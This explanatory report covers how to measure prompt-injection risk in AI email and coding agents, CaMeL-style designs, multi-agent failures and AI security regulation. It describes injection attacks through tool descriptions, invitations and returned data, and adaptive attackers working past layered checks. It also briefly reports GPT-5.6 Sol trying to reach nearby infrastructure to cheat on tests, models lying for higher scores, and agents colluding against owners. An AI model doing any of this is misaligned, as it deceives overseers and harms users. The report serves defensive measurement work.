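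It can be hard to tell from outside whether a maker has fixed a flaw. Nine servers with critical flaws disappeared between two of Padilla's scans. Their owners may have fixed the flaws or shut the servers down.

An inventory of components lists each tool with its publisher, version, permissions and the outside software in its code. When a new flaw appears in the CVE catalogue, a firm can look up whether any of its tools contain the affected component. The firm can measure how complete the inventory is by comparing it with its network logs. If the logs show connections to 20 tools and the inventory lists 18 of them, it covers 90%.

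An inventory goes out of date quickly if the tools change often. About three days after one of Padilla's scans, 41.6% of the servers it had found were gone. Many were probably small experiments, so a commercial calendar plug-in should last longer. But a firm whose staff can connect any server they find would need to update its inventory automatically.

Shaikh and Montaruli wrote a simple scanner that checks tool descriptions for suspicious instructions, encoded text and unusual length. It caught 20 of their 45 attacks, missing those in other languages and those that arrived in returned data. It also wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, often because they mentioned another tool for a good reason. At those rates, if 10 of 1,000 tools were poisoned, the scanner would catch four or five of them and flag about 71 harmless ones.

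The firm can test its tools in combination by connecting all those it plans to use, then planting hostile text in an invitation, an email and the description of a fake extra plug-in. To see how another tool affects a plug-in's security, it can run the same attacks with and without that tool connected. If 200 hostile invitations leak no letters when the mailbox is disconnected and ten when it is connected, the 5% leak rate comes entirely from the combination, and a score for the plug-in alone would have missed it.

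Such a test needs repeating when the firm adds a tool or changes the model. There is especially little evidence on products in which several agents pass work to one another. In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) examined 22 studies that had released code or data and found that most of the tests involved a single agent.

### Who can measure what

No single company can make all these measurements for the email assistant:

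| Evidence | Who can get it |
|---|---|
| Flaws in the plug-in's code and the components it contains | The plug-in's maker, and outsiders if the code is public |
| Changes to code on the maker's servers | The maker |
| How the model responds to hostile descriptions and data | The model's developer, and anyone who can send the model text |
| Permissions, and changes to descriptions | The email firm |
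| How all the tools behave together | The email firm, or the law office if it adds tools of its own |

This makes it easy for each company to leave the problem to another. Shaikh and Montaruli sent four organisations five reports about weaknesses in how their software handled tools, and the organisations rejected all five. The MCP software kit's team said the application should review tool calls. The developers of LangChain, a popular framework, said it was supposed to pass on tool descriptions unchanged. Microsoft said an attacker would already have to control the server, which its documentation describes as trusted. The maker of another framework, Haystack, expected users to vet outside servers, though it promised to explain the risk more clearly.

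Some of these replies are reasonable. A framework's developers can't know which instructions a firm wants in its tool descriptions, so a filter based on guesses will make mistakes. That argument applies less to detecting changes, since comparing two hashes requires no judgment about what a description means. The framework receives the description every time, so its developers are well placed to add this check.

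Under CoSAI's scheme, the email firm is accountable for the plug-in even though the plug-in's maker holds much of the evidence. The firm could use its contracts to require the maker to supply a component list, give notice of server changes and fix serious flaws within a set number of days. It could also ask the model's developer for separate success rates for attacks through tool descriptions and attacks through returned data. The firm would still have to choose the permissions and test the tools together.

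If the law office then connects a document-storage plug-in that the firm has never seen, the firm's test no longer covers the assistant the lawyers use. The firm can block such additions, or it can give the law office its hostile invitations and instructions for rerunning the test.

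## Measuring a whole system in its use case

If the law office reruns the firm's hostile invitations after adding its own plug-in, it tests the assistant its lawyers use, with the model, tools and filter working together. The office still has to decide how far an attack must get to count as a success. A hidden instruction might only distort a summary, or it might make the assistant send a client's letter to a stranger.

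### Three levels of success

Baek and colleagues distinguish three levels. In a model compromise, hostile text changes the model's response. In an agent compromise, it changes the agent's goal, state, plan or choice of action. System impact means an unauthorised, harmful or lasting change that a tester can verify, such as a letter arriving in a stranger's mailbox.

Suppose the hidden text altered the model's reply in 40 of the email firm's 200 runs. In 24 of these, the model issued a forbidden request to forward the message, and in six the message was sent. The firm could report rates of 20%, 12% and 3% from the same test. The model's developer would probably learn most from the first rate, while the law office cares most about the last.

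Published attack success rates mix these levels. AiTM, a study of intercepted messages between agents, counted one attack as successful if it changed the answers to multiple-choice questions in the way the attacker wanted. AgentDojo comes closer to measuring system impact. It contains 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases in simulated software for email, banking, travel and office work. The attacker's instructions arrive in data that a tool returns, and a check written for each task determines whether the agent achieved the attacker's goal. Testers can also see whether the agent still completed the user's task.

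The 22 studies that Baek and colleagues examined concentrate on prompt injection, jailbreaks, attacks through tools and memory poisoning (planting false information in what an agent stores). They pay less attention to human oversight and to attacks whose effects last from one session to the next. Only seven of the studies test a defence. Six involve several agents, and only one of the 11 benchmarks in the review does. These gaps may be smaller in the field as a whole, because the review left out studies that released no code or data, and ten of the 11 benchmarks come from the same studies.

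If the law office's assistant kept notes on clients, an attack could have lasting effects. A hostile email on Monday could plant a false payment address that the assistant might use on Friday. A test that wiped the assistant's memory after each email would miss this. AgentLAB, a benchmark with 644 attack cases, includes tests that plant a false memory in one phase and check in a later phase whether the agent acts on it.

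### The same model in three uses

Suppose three products run on the same model, and hostile text sways that model 2% of the time in each. The first summarises articles and has no tools. The second is an email assistant. Its permissions allow half of the harmful actions, and its checks miss 20% of those. The third is a coding agent that runs overnight unsupervised. Its permissions allow 90% of the harmful actions, and its checks miss 90% of those.

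| | Summariser | Email assistant | Unattended coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile text sways the model | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Permissions allow the action | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Checks miss the action | No action to check | 20% | 90% |
| Harmful actions per hostile input | 0% | 0.2% | 1.62% |
| Harmful actions in 1,000 hostile inputs | 0 | 2 | About 16 |

For the email assistant, the calculation is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.002. For the coding agent, it is 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0162, about eight times as high. A benchmark of the model alone, such as b3, would give all three the same score.

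The table also helps the owner decide what to fix. Using a model half as easy to sway would reduce the coding agent's harmful actions from about 16 to 8. Keeping the same model but adding checks as good as the email assistant's would reduce them to about 4.

The summariser's score of zero counts only actions. In 20 of the 1,000 cases, hostile text would still influence what the reader sees, and someone who sold shares because of a false summary could lose a lot of money. The tester should measure model compromise for this product, because false summaries are the main way it can cause harm.

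### When the layers fail together

Multiplying the percentages is correct only if the tester measures each layer on the attacks that got past the layers before it. Companies may instead test each layer separately, with different attacks. Suppose the email assistant's checker is also a language model, and wording that works on the first model tends to work on the second. The checker might miss 20% of forbidden requests in general but 80% of those that come from a successful injection. The true rate would then be 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8%, four times the figure in the table.

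An attacker who adapts to all the layers at once is a bigger problem. Of the 1,000 hostile inputs, 20 sway the model, ten of those lead to an action the permissions allow, and two of those ten also get past the checks. An attacker with a private copy of the assistant can search for one of those two and then send only that input. If it works every time, the attacker's success rate is 100%, even though the average across all 1,000 inputs was 0.2%.

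Even without a private copy, an attacker who can guess what the assistant has permission to do can double the success rate to 0.4% by requesting only those actions. If error messages show which layer stopped an attempt, the attacker can also work on the layers one at a time, like the burglar with Bellovin's three locks.

Some attacks don't need to persuade the model. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes an Anthropic-commissioned test of an automatic approval setting in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. The researcher Johann Rehberger then used an attack that never told the model to do anything harmful, and it succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts.

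Both results can be right. If the 720 runs were independent, zero successes would put the true rate for such attacks below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. If the result depended almost entirely on the scenario, the test would amount to 72 trials, and the limit would be about 4%. Neither limit applies to kinds of attack missing from the 72 scenarios.

The most direct remedy is to attack the assembled product, let the attacker adapt to every layer, and count the harmful actions that result. Baek and colleagues warn that individually permitted actions can break a security rule in combination, such as opening a client's letter and then writing to a stranger. The tester therefore has to follow the whole sequence of actions. Rates for separate layers still help engineers see which layer to improve.

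### How the use case should change the test

A test should reflect how much text from strangers reaches the model. The bakery could take cake orders through a web form with a few fixed fields, while the law office has to accept letters and attachments from anyone. The law office's tester should plant hostile text everywhere the assistant reads, including attachments and the notes of meeting invitations. If 0.2% of hostile inputs cause a harmful action, an office that receives ten a year can expect one harmful action every 50 years, and an office that receives 1,000 a year can expect two every year.

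The assistant's permissions determine which goals to give the attacker. The tester can list every action the assistant can take, then try to trigger each one and the most dangerous combinations. An assistant that can only draft replies needs a different list from one that can send them.

The test should also account for whether someone can undo the damage. A lawyer can cancel a false meeting invitation but can't take back a letter once a stranger has read it. For reversible actions, the tester should record how long it takes someone to notice and fix the damage. The overnight coding agent might have eight hours to build on a mistake before anyone looks. For irreversible actions, the tester should mainly measure how often the system prevents them.

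Human review is easy to overrate, because people who expect an attack pay more attention than people who approve requests all day. Baek and colleagues argue that an approval button doesn't by itself give people meaningful control. Reviewers may get tired, trust the machine too much or lack context, and an agent's misleading explanation can persuade them to agree. The firm could measure how often the office's lawyers approve forbidden requests by mixing 20 harmless imitations into the 1,000 ordinary requests they see in a week. If they approved five of the imitations, the miss rate would be 25%, although with so few trials the 95% interval runs from about 11% to 47%.

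The more valuable the thing a system protects, the harder the tester should try to break the system. Because a merger document is worth more to an attacker than a list of cake orders, the law office's test should allow more attempts and use more skilled attackers than the bakery's. The office should also require a lower rate of harmful actions, because its expected loss from each one is higher.

### What developers publish for each product

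Developers report many of their security tests in system cards, which they publish when they release a model. In 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four companies. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 covered prompt injection in general tool use, coding, browsing and computer use, in which the model operates a screen. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered it only in connectors, which link a model to outside services, and gave a single score for known attacks. Google had published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta used the AgentDojo benchmark.

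Anthropic's system cards show how much a model's security depends on the product it is used in. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that no attack succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

More recent cards report lower rates. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the card for Claude Opus 5 lists a 0% attack success rate for browsing. In the same card, from July 2026, Anthropic says that prompt injection was the area of agent safety in which Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives figures that OpenAI reported in October.

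| Setting | Model | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | No successes in 200 attempts, without safeguards |
| Computer use | Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200, without safeguards; 57.1% after 200 with safeguards |
| Browsing | Claude Opus 5 | 0% across 129 scenarios |
| General test by Gray Swan | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8 |
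| Instructions hidden in outside content | GPT-6 Sol | 97.13% robustness |
| Instructions given directly | GPT-6 Sol | 99.99% robustness |

Comparing GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% (100% minus OpenAI's 97.13%) with Opus 5's 2.0% shows very little about which is easier to attack. The companies used different attacks and tasks, and the 2.0% allows 15 attempts.

In the computer-use tests, the attack success rate rose from 17.8% after one attempt to 78.6% after 200, so a company could report very different figures for the same product depending on how many attempts it counted. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable at 17.8% per attempt, the rate would have reached about 86% after only ten attempts. Because it was still lower than that after 200, some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others.

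Safeguards can make as much difference as the model. Anthropic ran an adaptive attacker against several older models in a browser, with up to 100 attempts in each environment. Without safeguards, 13.8% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8.0% against Claude Opus 4.5. With Anthropic's improved safeguards, the rates were 1.9% and 1.4%. The gap between the models shrank from 5.8 percentage points to 0.5, so which of the two a finished browsing product uses would matter less to someone choosing it.

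Even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty. If the 129 browsing scenarios were a random sample of what attackers might do, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. But the company chose the scenarios, so they aren't a random sample. OpenAI faces a similar problem with older tests. *GPT-Red* (2026) says that OpenAI's latest models score too well on the commonly used robustness tests for those tests to be informative. OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, to find weaknesses that those tests miss.

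Model names can also cause confusion. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, and approved organisations can apply for access to Mythos. A misuse test could therefore give very different results for Fable and Mythos, even though they have the same weights.

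An outside tester can remove some of these differences by running the same attacks on every model, as Gray Swan now does in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

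Google's model did best, although the company had published no injection results for the previous generation. A missing figure in a system card therefore isn't evidence that a model is weak. The tracker is far better than the system cards for comparing models, but it can't rank the products that other companies build on those models, since each product has its own permissions, filters and users.

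### Designs that limit what a swayed model can do

All these rates measure how often an attack succeeds. Developers usually try to reduce them by making the model harder to fool, but they can also assume that hostile text will sometimes fool it and restrict what can happen next. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this by separating the choice of actions from the reading of untrusted text.

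*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its main parts: two language models and a custom interpreter, which is the program that carries out the plan. Suppose a lawyer asks the email assistant to send Bob the minutes of the last meeting. CaMeL would handle the request roughly as follows:

1. The first model, called the Privileged LLM, reads the lawyer's request but none of the mail. It writes a short program that finds the minutes, looks up Bob's address and sends the minutes to it.
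2. The interpreter runs the program and fetches the email that contains the minutes.
3. The second model, called the Quarantined LLM, extracts the minutes from the email. It has no access to tools.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before each tool call, it checks this record against the firm's security policies, such as a rule that minutes may go only to people who attended the meeting.

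If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox, the Quarantined LLM may be misled by it, but the program has no step that forwards the inbox and the Quarantined LLM can't add one. If an attacker instead replaced Bob's address with another, the program would try to send the minutes there, but the interpreter would block the message because the new address doesn't belong to anyone who attended.

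Unlike a low attack success rate, this guarantees that hostile text, however well crafted, cannot determine the assistant's actions or make it send data where the policies forbid it. The guarantee depends on the interpreter working correctly and the policies covering every dangerous route, including meeting invitations.

The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the content is true. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes attacks on an agent's control flow, which give it a different task, from attacks on its data flow, which keep the task the same but supply false content. CaMeL is designed to stop the first kind. In an attack of the second kind, the assistant could send the right document to the right person, but with contents that hostile text had changed. A test of such a system should therefore check both its actions and the accuracy of its output.

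*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the prompt injection attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of the tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that, on the same benchmark, CaMeL was much more secure than several other defences, including spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, at a "comparatively modest utility cost". Nasr and colleagues had broken both spotlighting and prompt sandwiching with adaptive attacks.

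However, how much usefulness is lost depends on the task. The Privileged LLM must write its plan without reading any untrusted text, which is easy when the lawyer names the document and the recipient. It is much harder when the request is "do whatever the court's email asks", because the right actions depend on the email. If ten of AgentDojo's 97 tasks were of this type and CaMeL failed them all, its completion rate would fall by only about ten percentage points, but a law office that mostly made such requests would find the assistant nearly useless.

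*Can CaMeLs Talk?* suggests that the loss in usefulness will probably shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. This seems likely for tasks where a good plan exists but today's models fail to write it. Better planning will help less when the next step depends on text that the planner isn't allowed to read. The firm could let lawyers approve extra steps in those cases, but the assistant's security would then depend partly on how carefully the lawyers read the requests.

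Testers of a product built this way can focus less on how often hostile text fools the model and more on trying every route by which data could leave, looking for missing policies, and counting the legitimate tasks the system blocks. A gap in the policies is also easier to fix than a weakness in a model, because the firm can add a rule and rerun the check.

Later work has applied CaMeL's design to several agents that work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* gives an example in which injected text reaches both a database agent and the coordinating agent. CaMeL treats the text as untrusted in both agents because it arrives through tool outputs, so it can't change either agent's plan.

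### Agents that are safe alone

Products that use several agents need this kind of protection because testing each agent separately can miss a serious flaw. For example, the OpenAI agent that stopped until another agent told it to go ahead might have passed if tested alone. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 197 works on the security of such systems and describes harmless pieces of a prompt that become harmful when combined, true reports that lead a group to a false conclusion, and hostile text that passes through honest agents to one with powerful tools.

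Suppose the email firm divides its assistant into a reader, which summarises incoming mail, and a sender, which writes to clients. Both pass when tested separately, the reader because it has no tools and can't leak anything, and the sender because it never receives a stranger's email. Once the firm connects them, a hidden instruction in an email can get into the reader's summary, and the sender may follow it because it treats the summary as trusted.

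Yang and colleagues call this a composition-induced effect, because it appears only when the agents are combined. Other failures already exist in one agent, and interaction makes them more likely or more damaging. The firm can find out which kind it has by removing the connection between the agents and repeating the attacks. Suppose an assistant leaks letters in 12 of 200 attacks when it receives messages from a research agent. If it leaks letters in only 4 of the 200 without those messages, the interaction has tripled the risk. If it still leaks them in 12, the research agent isn't contributing to the problem.

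Some failures, such as two agents secretly cooperating against their owner, have no single-agent version to compare with. Yang and colleagues say that tests of such failures need to keep the relationship between the agents and compare different versions of it.

More agents don't always mean more protection. Suppose three agents vote on whether an email is hostile, and each misses 10% of hostile emails. If their mistakes were independent, the majority vote would miss only 2.8%. But if all three use the same model and read the same text, they may make the same mistakes, and the vote could miss nearly 10%. Yang and colleagues warn that shared models and sources can make agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. A tester should measure how often the agents fail on the same emails.

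The arrangement of the agents also affects security, but no arrangement is best against every attack. Baek and colleagues compare AiTM with MAMA, a study of how private information leaks between agents. Chains, in which each agent passes its work to the next, were especially vulnerable to message tampering in AiTM but were generally among the arrangements that leaked less in MAMA. These results don't contradict each other, because the two studies gave their attackers different powers and measured different harms.

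Monitoring has to cover the connections between agents. A monitor that covers only the reader agent detects an odd summary, and one that covers only the sender agent detects a permitted message. A monitor that follows a client's letter through the whole system is more likely to detect the leak. Yang and colleagues point out that such broad monitoring also concentrates sensitive information in one place. If the monitor kept copies of all the letters, it could become the law office's most attractive target for attackers.

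Measurement is even harder when agents can create or admit new agents. A developer might claim that a group of nine agents reaches correct decisions as long as fewer than a third are malicious. The group would meet that condition with two malicious agents (22%). If an attacker added three more, five of the 12 agents (42%) would be malicious, and the claim would no longer apply. Yang and colleagues therefore consider such claims incomplete unless the developer explains who can join the group and how new members gain trust.

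## Whether guidance should target capabilities or outcomes

The law office can attack its own assistant and decide which results to accept. A standards body writes for thousands of companies whose products it will never see, so it has to choose what to ask of all of them. Goldman described this as a choice between capabilities and outcomes, but that choice can be interpreted in at least three ways.

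"Capabilities" can mean a model's abilities or an organisation's. Guidance on a model's abilities might require a developer to restrict access to any model that can break into well-defended computers by itself. This is a capability trigger, because the model's ability determines when the precautions apply. Guidance on an organisation's abilities might set a defence requirement, such as that the email firm can detect a leaked letter within a day and disconnect the calendar plug-in within an hour. An outcome requirement specifies only the result, such as that no letter reaches a stranger without a lawyer's approval.

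A capability trigger determines when a rule applies, while defence and outcome requirements determine what the rule requires. One document can therefore combine a capability trigger with either type of requirement. It is harder to choose between requiring defences and requiring outcomes.

### Capability triggers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two cybersecurity thresholds for the company's own models. A model reaches "High" if it removes a bottleneck to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new types of attack when given a general goal. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

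The argument for a capability trigger has three premises:

1. A model with certain abilities could cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
2. People would feel the harm immediately or have no feasible way to prevent it once it was under way.
3. The developer can measure the ability before releasing the model.

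If all three are true, the developer should respond to the capability instead of waiting for the harm. An outcome requirement would be a poor substitute, because the first bad outcome might be a catastrophe.

To measure a capability, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the best available supporting software. This approximates what a determined attacker could get from the model. OpenAI runs automated tests first, and for each one it chooses in advance a score that signals the model may have reached a threshold. Experts may then investigate further. An internal group weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. OpenAI treats each measurement as a lower bound, since someone may later get more out of the same model.

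The Critical trigger came into use in 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

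Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 newer ones. While taking it, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, the model also built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

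Evidence of this kind is easier to check than a benchmark score, because the software's maker can confirm each flaw. OpenAI later gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security specialists. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classified as high severity. OpenAI released the model only to a small group of vetted customers.

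The most serious objection is that OpenAI defines the trigger for safeguards much more precisely than the safeguards themselves. Safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, argues that the framework is a weak commitment because its sections on safeguards generally don't state a level of assurance. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI added filters and monitoring and judged the combined safeguards sufficient, but it did not say what refusal rate would have been too low.

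The protections for Critical models were also unfinished. In the 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI committed to halting development of a Critical model until it had specified the safeguards such a model needed, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was under way, 11 days after OpenAI said that Astra might be Critical.

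A defender can reply that nobody knows how to calculate the remaining risk of a catastrophe, and that a trigger at least forces a company to act at a definite point. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development when it could not rule out the Critical level, before it had proof. This is a good argument that triggers are useful, but it doesn't help an outsider judge the safeguards, because the same company sets the threshold, runs the tests, judges the protection and profits from the release. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally capable model without comparable safeguards. It would have to admit this publicly, stay more protective than the competitor and conclude that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

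A capability trigger also provides little information about whether a product is secure, which was McGraw's point about benchmarks. Astra is better at attacking computers than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it seems less likely to do so without permission. OpenAI gave both models very hard tasks and left nearby infrastructure that they could attack to cheat. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach that infrastructure in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The email firm could learn from a Critical rating that the model would be valuable to a thief, but not whether a hidden instruction in an email can fool it.

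Triggers would be more useful to outsiders if all developers used the same ones. In late 2026, OpenAI proposed shared thresholds, with developers showing adequate safeguards before crossing each one. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the company suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower scores mean better predictions. A model that gives each correct next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10.

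Perplexity is a flawed shared measure because it depends on the test text and on how a model divides that text into tokens. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to a TechCrunch report that InfoCom cites. The values OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

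### Defence requirements

In an August 2025 concept paper, NIST proposed defence requirements for AI that differ by use case. Its catalogue SP 800-53 lists security controls for US federal systems, and an overlay is a selection of these controls, adjusted to a particular situation. The proposed overlays cover five cases: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The email firm might use the single-agent overlay, and the company that trained its model might use the developer overlay. The bakery and the law office would start from the same overlay, so each would still have to adjust it to its own potential losses.

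ETSI, a European standards organisation, instead arranges its requirements by stage of a system's life. Its standard EN 304 223 has 13 principles that cover five stages, from design to end of life. The principles include tracking a system's assets, securing its infrastructure and supply chain, and monitoring its behaviour.

The case for defence requirements starts from advice Vassilev gave Goldman in Arlington. No finite set of guardrails stops every hostile prompt, he said, so companies should keep updating their guardrails, search for new attacks themselves, and be able to limit the damage and recover. Some attacks will succeed, and nobody can list them all in advance, but an organisation can prepare its response, which also affects how much harm an attack does. If a hijacked assistant sends out ten letters an hour, a firm that notices after one hour loses 10 letters, compared with 720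 if it notices after three days.

An auditor can check such preparations today. NIST's guide to assessing SP 800-53 controls describes three methods: examining documents and settings, interviewing staff, and testing the control itself.

However, a company can have every defence on a list and still leak its clients' letters. Measures of process maturity have the same weakness. The problem is worse if Herley is right, because new attacks keep adding items to such lists and no evidence can remove any. Completing the list can also become the goal if the people who fill it in care more about passing the audit than about protecting the letters.

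A reasonable answer is to test the defence with exercises. The law office could ask someone to send a harmless imitation of a client's letter to an outside address once a month, without warning the staff. If the firm noticed 9 of 12 such leaks, with a median delay of four hours, the office would have a measure of detection that doesn't depend on how many real attackers there are. The exercises would still cover only the routes their organisers had thought of.

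### Outcome requirements

An outcome requirement is attractive because clients care whether their letters stay private, not how the firm manages it. It also lets each company find the cheapest way to get the result, and it doesn't go out of date when a new defence appears. But somebody has to measure the outcome, and a year without a known leak may mean that the assistant resisted every attack, that nobody attacked it, or that nobody noticed a leak. Two of the organisations that Claude models broke into had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them.

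One reply is that guidance can require a specific test result. For example, the system must not send a message without approval in any of 1,000 attacks by an independent team with a fixed budget. This requirement is measurable, but it is narrower than what clients want, and its value depends on how good the team is.

The actual documents avoid this problem by leaving the outcomes vague. NIST's Cyber AI Profile, a preliminary draft published in December 2025, applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. NIST calls the framework's entries outcomes, and one is "Incidents are contained". Each organisation sets its own target and compares its current state with it. Many people would describe containing incidents as a defensive capability, so two people in Arlington could have recommended the same NIST document while one argued for capabilities and the other for outcomes.

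Article 15 of the EU AI Act is legally binding, but it doesn't set a numerical threshold either. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the systems must resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The article lists several attacks that providers must address where appropriate, including data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err. It also requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, so legislators required a level of security before there was an agreed way to measure it.

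The email assistant would probably fall outside Article 15 unless a customer used it for something on the Act's high-risk list, such as filtering job applications. After an amendment in July 2026, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on that list and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Article 55 covers the underlying model and combines a capability trigger with a required outcome. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for models with especially strong capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must ensure "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and for its physical infrastructure. The article names the two separately, and their security is also measured separately, because a model's resistance to hostile prompts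 does not depend on how well the server holding its weights is protected. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

The evidence that counts under each document is different:

| Document | Target | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | What the model can do | Benchmark scores, expert assessments and an internal group's judgment |
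| NIST's overlays | The organisation's defences | Documents, interviews and tests of each control |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | The organisation's defences | Records of how it follows each principle |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Outcomes in general terms | The organisation's comparison of its current and target states |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | An appropriate level of security | Technical documentation and a conformity assessment, which the provider often carries out itself |
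| EU AI Act, Article 55 | An adequate level of security for the most capable models | Model evaluations, including adversarial tests, and adherence to a code of practice |

None of the NIST controls in the email firm's overlay requires it to calculate an attack success rate, and OpenAI could rate the firm's model as Critical without examining the firm.

### What regulators do when outcomes are hard to measure

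Regulators of food, chemicals and pollution faced a similar choice long before AI. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes three types of rule by the stage of a company's work that they affect. A technology-based rule specifies what equipment or method to use. A performance-based rule specifies the result. A management-based rule makes the company analyse its own hazards and plan how to control them.

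An outcome requirement for AI is a performance-based rule. Defence requirements can be technology-based, such as "use multifactor authentication", or management-based, such as "find out how letters could leak and decide how to prevent it". Capability triggers are similar to the US chemical-safety rules of 1992, which apply only to companies that use more than a set amount of certain dangerous substances.

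Food safety shows why a regulator might choose a management-based rule. By law, American meat inspectors must look at and smell carcasses, but bacteria are hard to detect this way. Under 1996 US Department of Agriculture rules, meat companies must also identify the hazards at each step of processing and the points where those hazards can be controlled. They set a limit for each point, monitor it, and correct the process when the limit is exceeded. If the email firm worked this way, one control point would be the program that sends messages. The limit might be zero messages sent without approval, and the correction might be to disconnect the mailbox until someone finds the cause.

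Coglianese and Lazer argue that the right type of rule depends on two conditions. If the regulator can measure the result cheaply, a performance-based rule works well. If the companies are alike and their technology is stable, the regulator can work out one good method and require every company to use it. Management-based rules make most sense where neither condition holds, because the companies then know far more than the regulator about their own risks. The four parts of an AI system differ on both conditions.

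Testers can measure an attack success rate for the underlying model, but the rate depends on the attacker, and a poisoned model may pass every test. Developers also replace their models every few months. For these reasons, the best case is for a management-based rule that makes developers look for weaknesses, publish their methods and respond to what they find. A fixed maximum success rate would mostly reward developers for doing well on one set of attacks.

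For infrastructure, a regulator can measure some results directly, such as whether a server can reach a forbidden address or how many days an owner takes to install a fix. This makes performance-based rules practical for much of the infrastructure. Technology-based rules are practical too, because many companies use similar chips, cloud services and serving software. Both kinds of rule work less well against theft by a capable state, because nobody can observe how many such operations a company would withstand. RAND defines its higher security levels by the attacker and has to rely on expert opinion about which measures would help.

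Third-party tools vary widely, but some checks work the same way for all of them. A regulator could simply require firms to compare the hash of a tool's description with the approved hash, whether the tool is a calendar or a payment service. The danger from combining tools, however, differs in every product. A management-based rule would leave the email firm to analyse its own combination.

Some harmful outcomes are visible in ordinary use, such as a letter sent to the wrong client. A performance-based rule could allow one such error in 10,000 replies. To be 95% confident that an assistant meets this limit, someone would have to check about 30,000 replies and find no errors. The law office sends 1,000 replies a week and would need 30 weeks, but a bakery that sent 50 a week would need more than 11 years. If 500 law offices each checked their own replies and shared only the totals, together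 they could check more than 30,000 in a day. Attacks are harder to measure this way because they are rare, hidden and different for each customer, so a management-based rule that requires regular exercises is more realistic for them.

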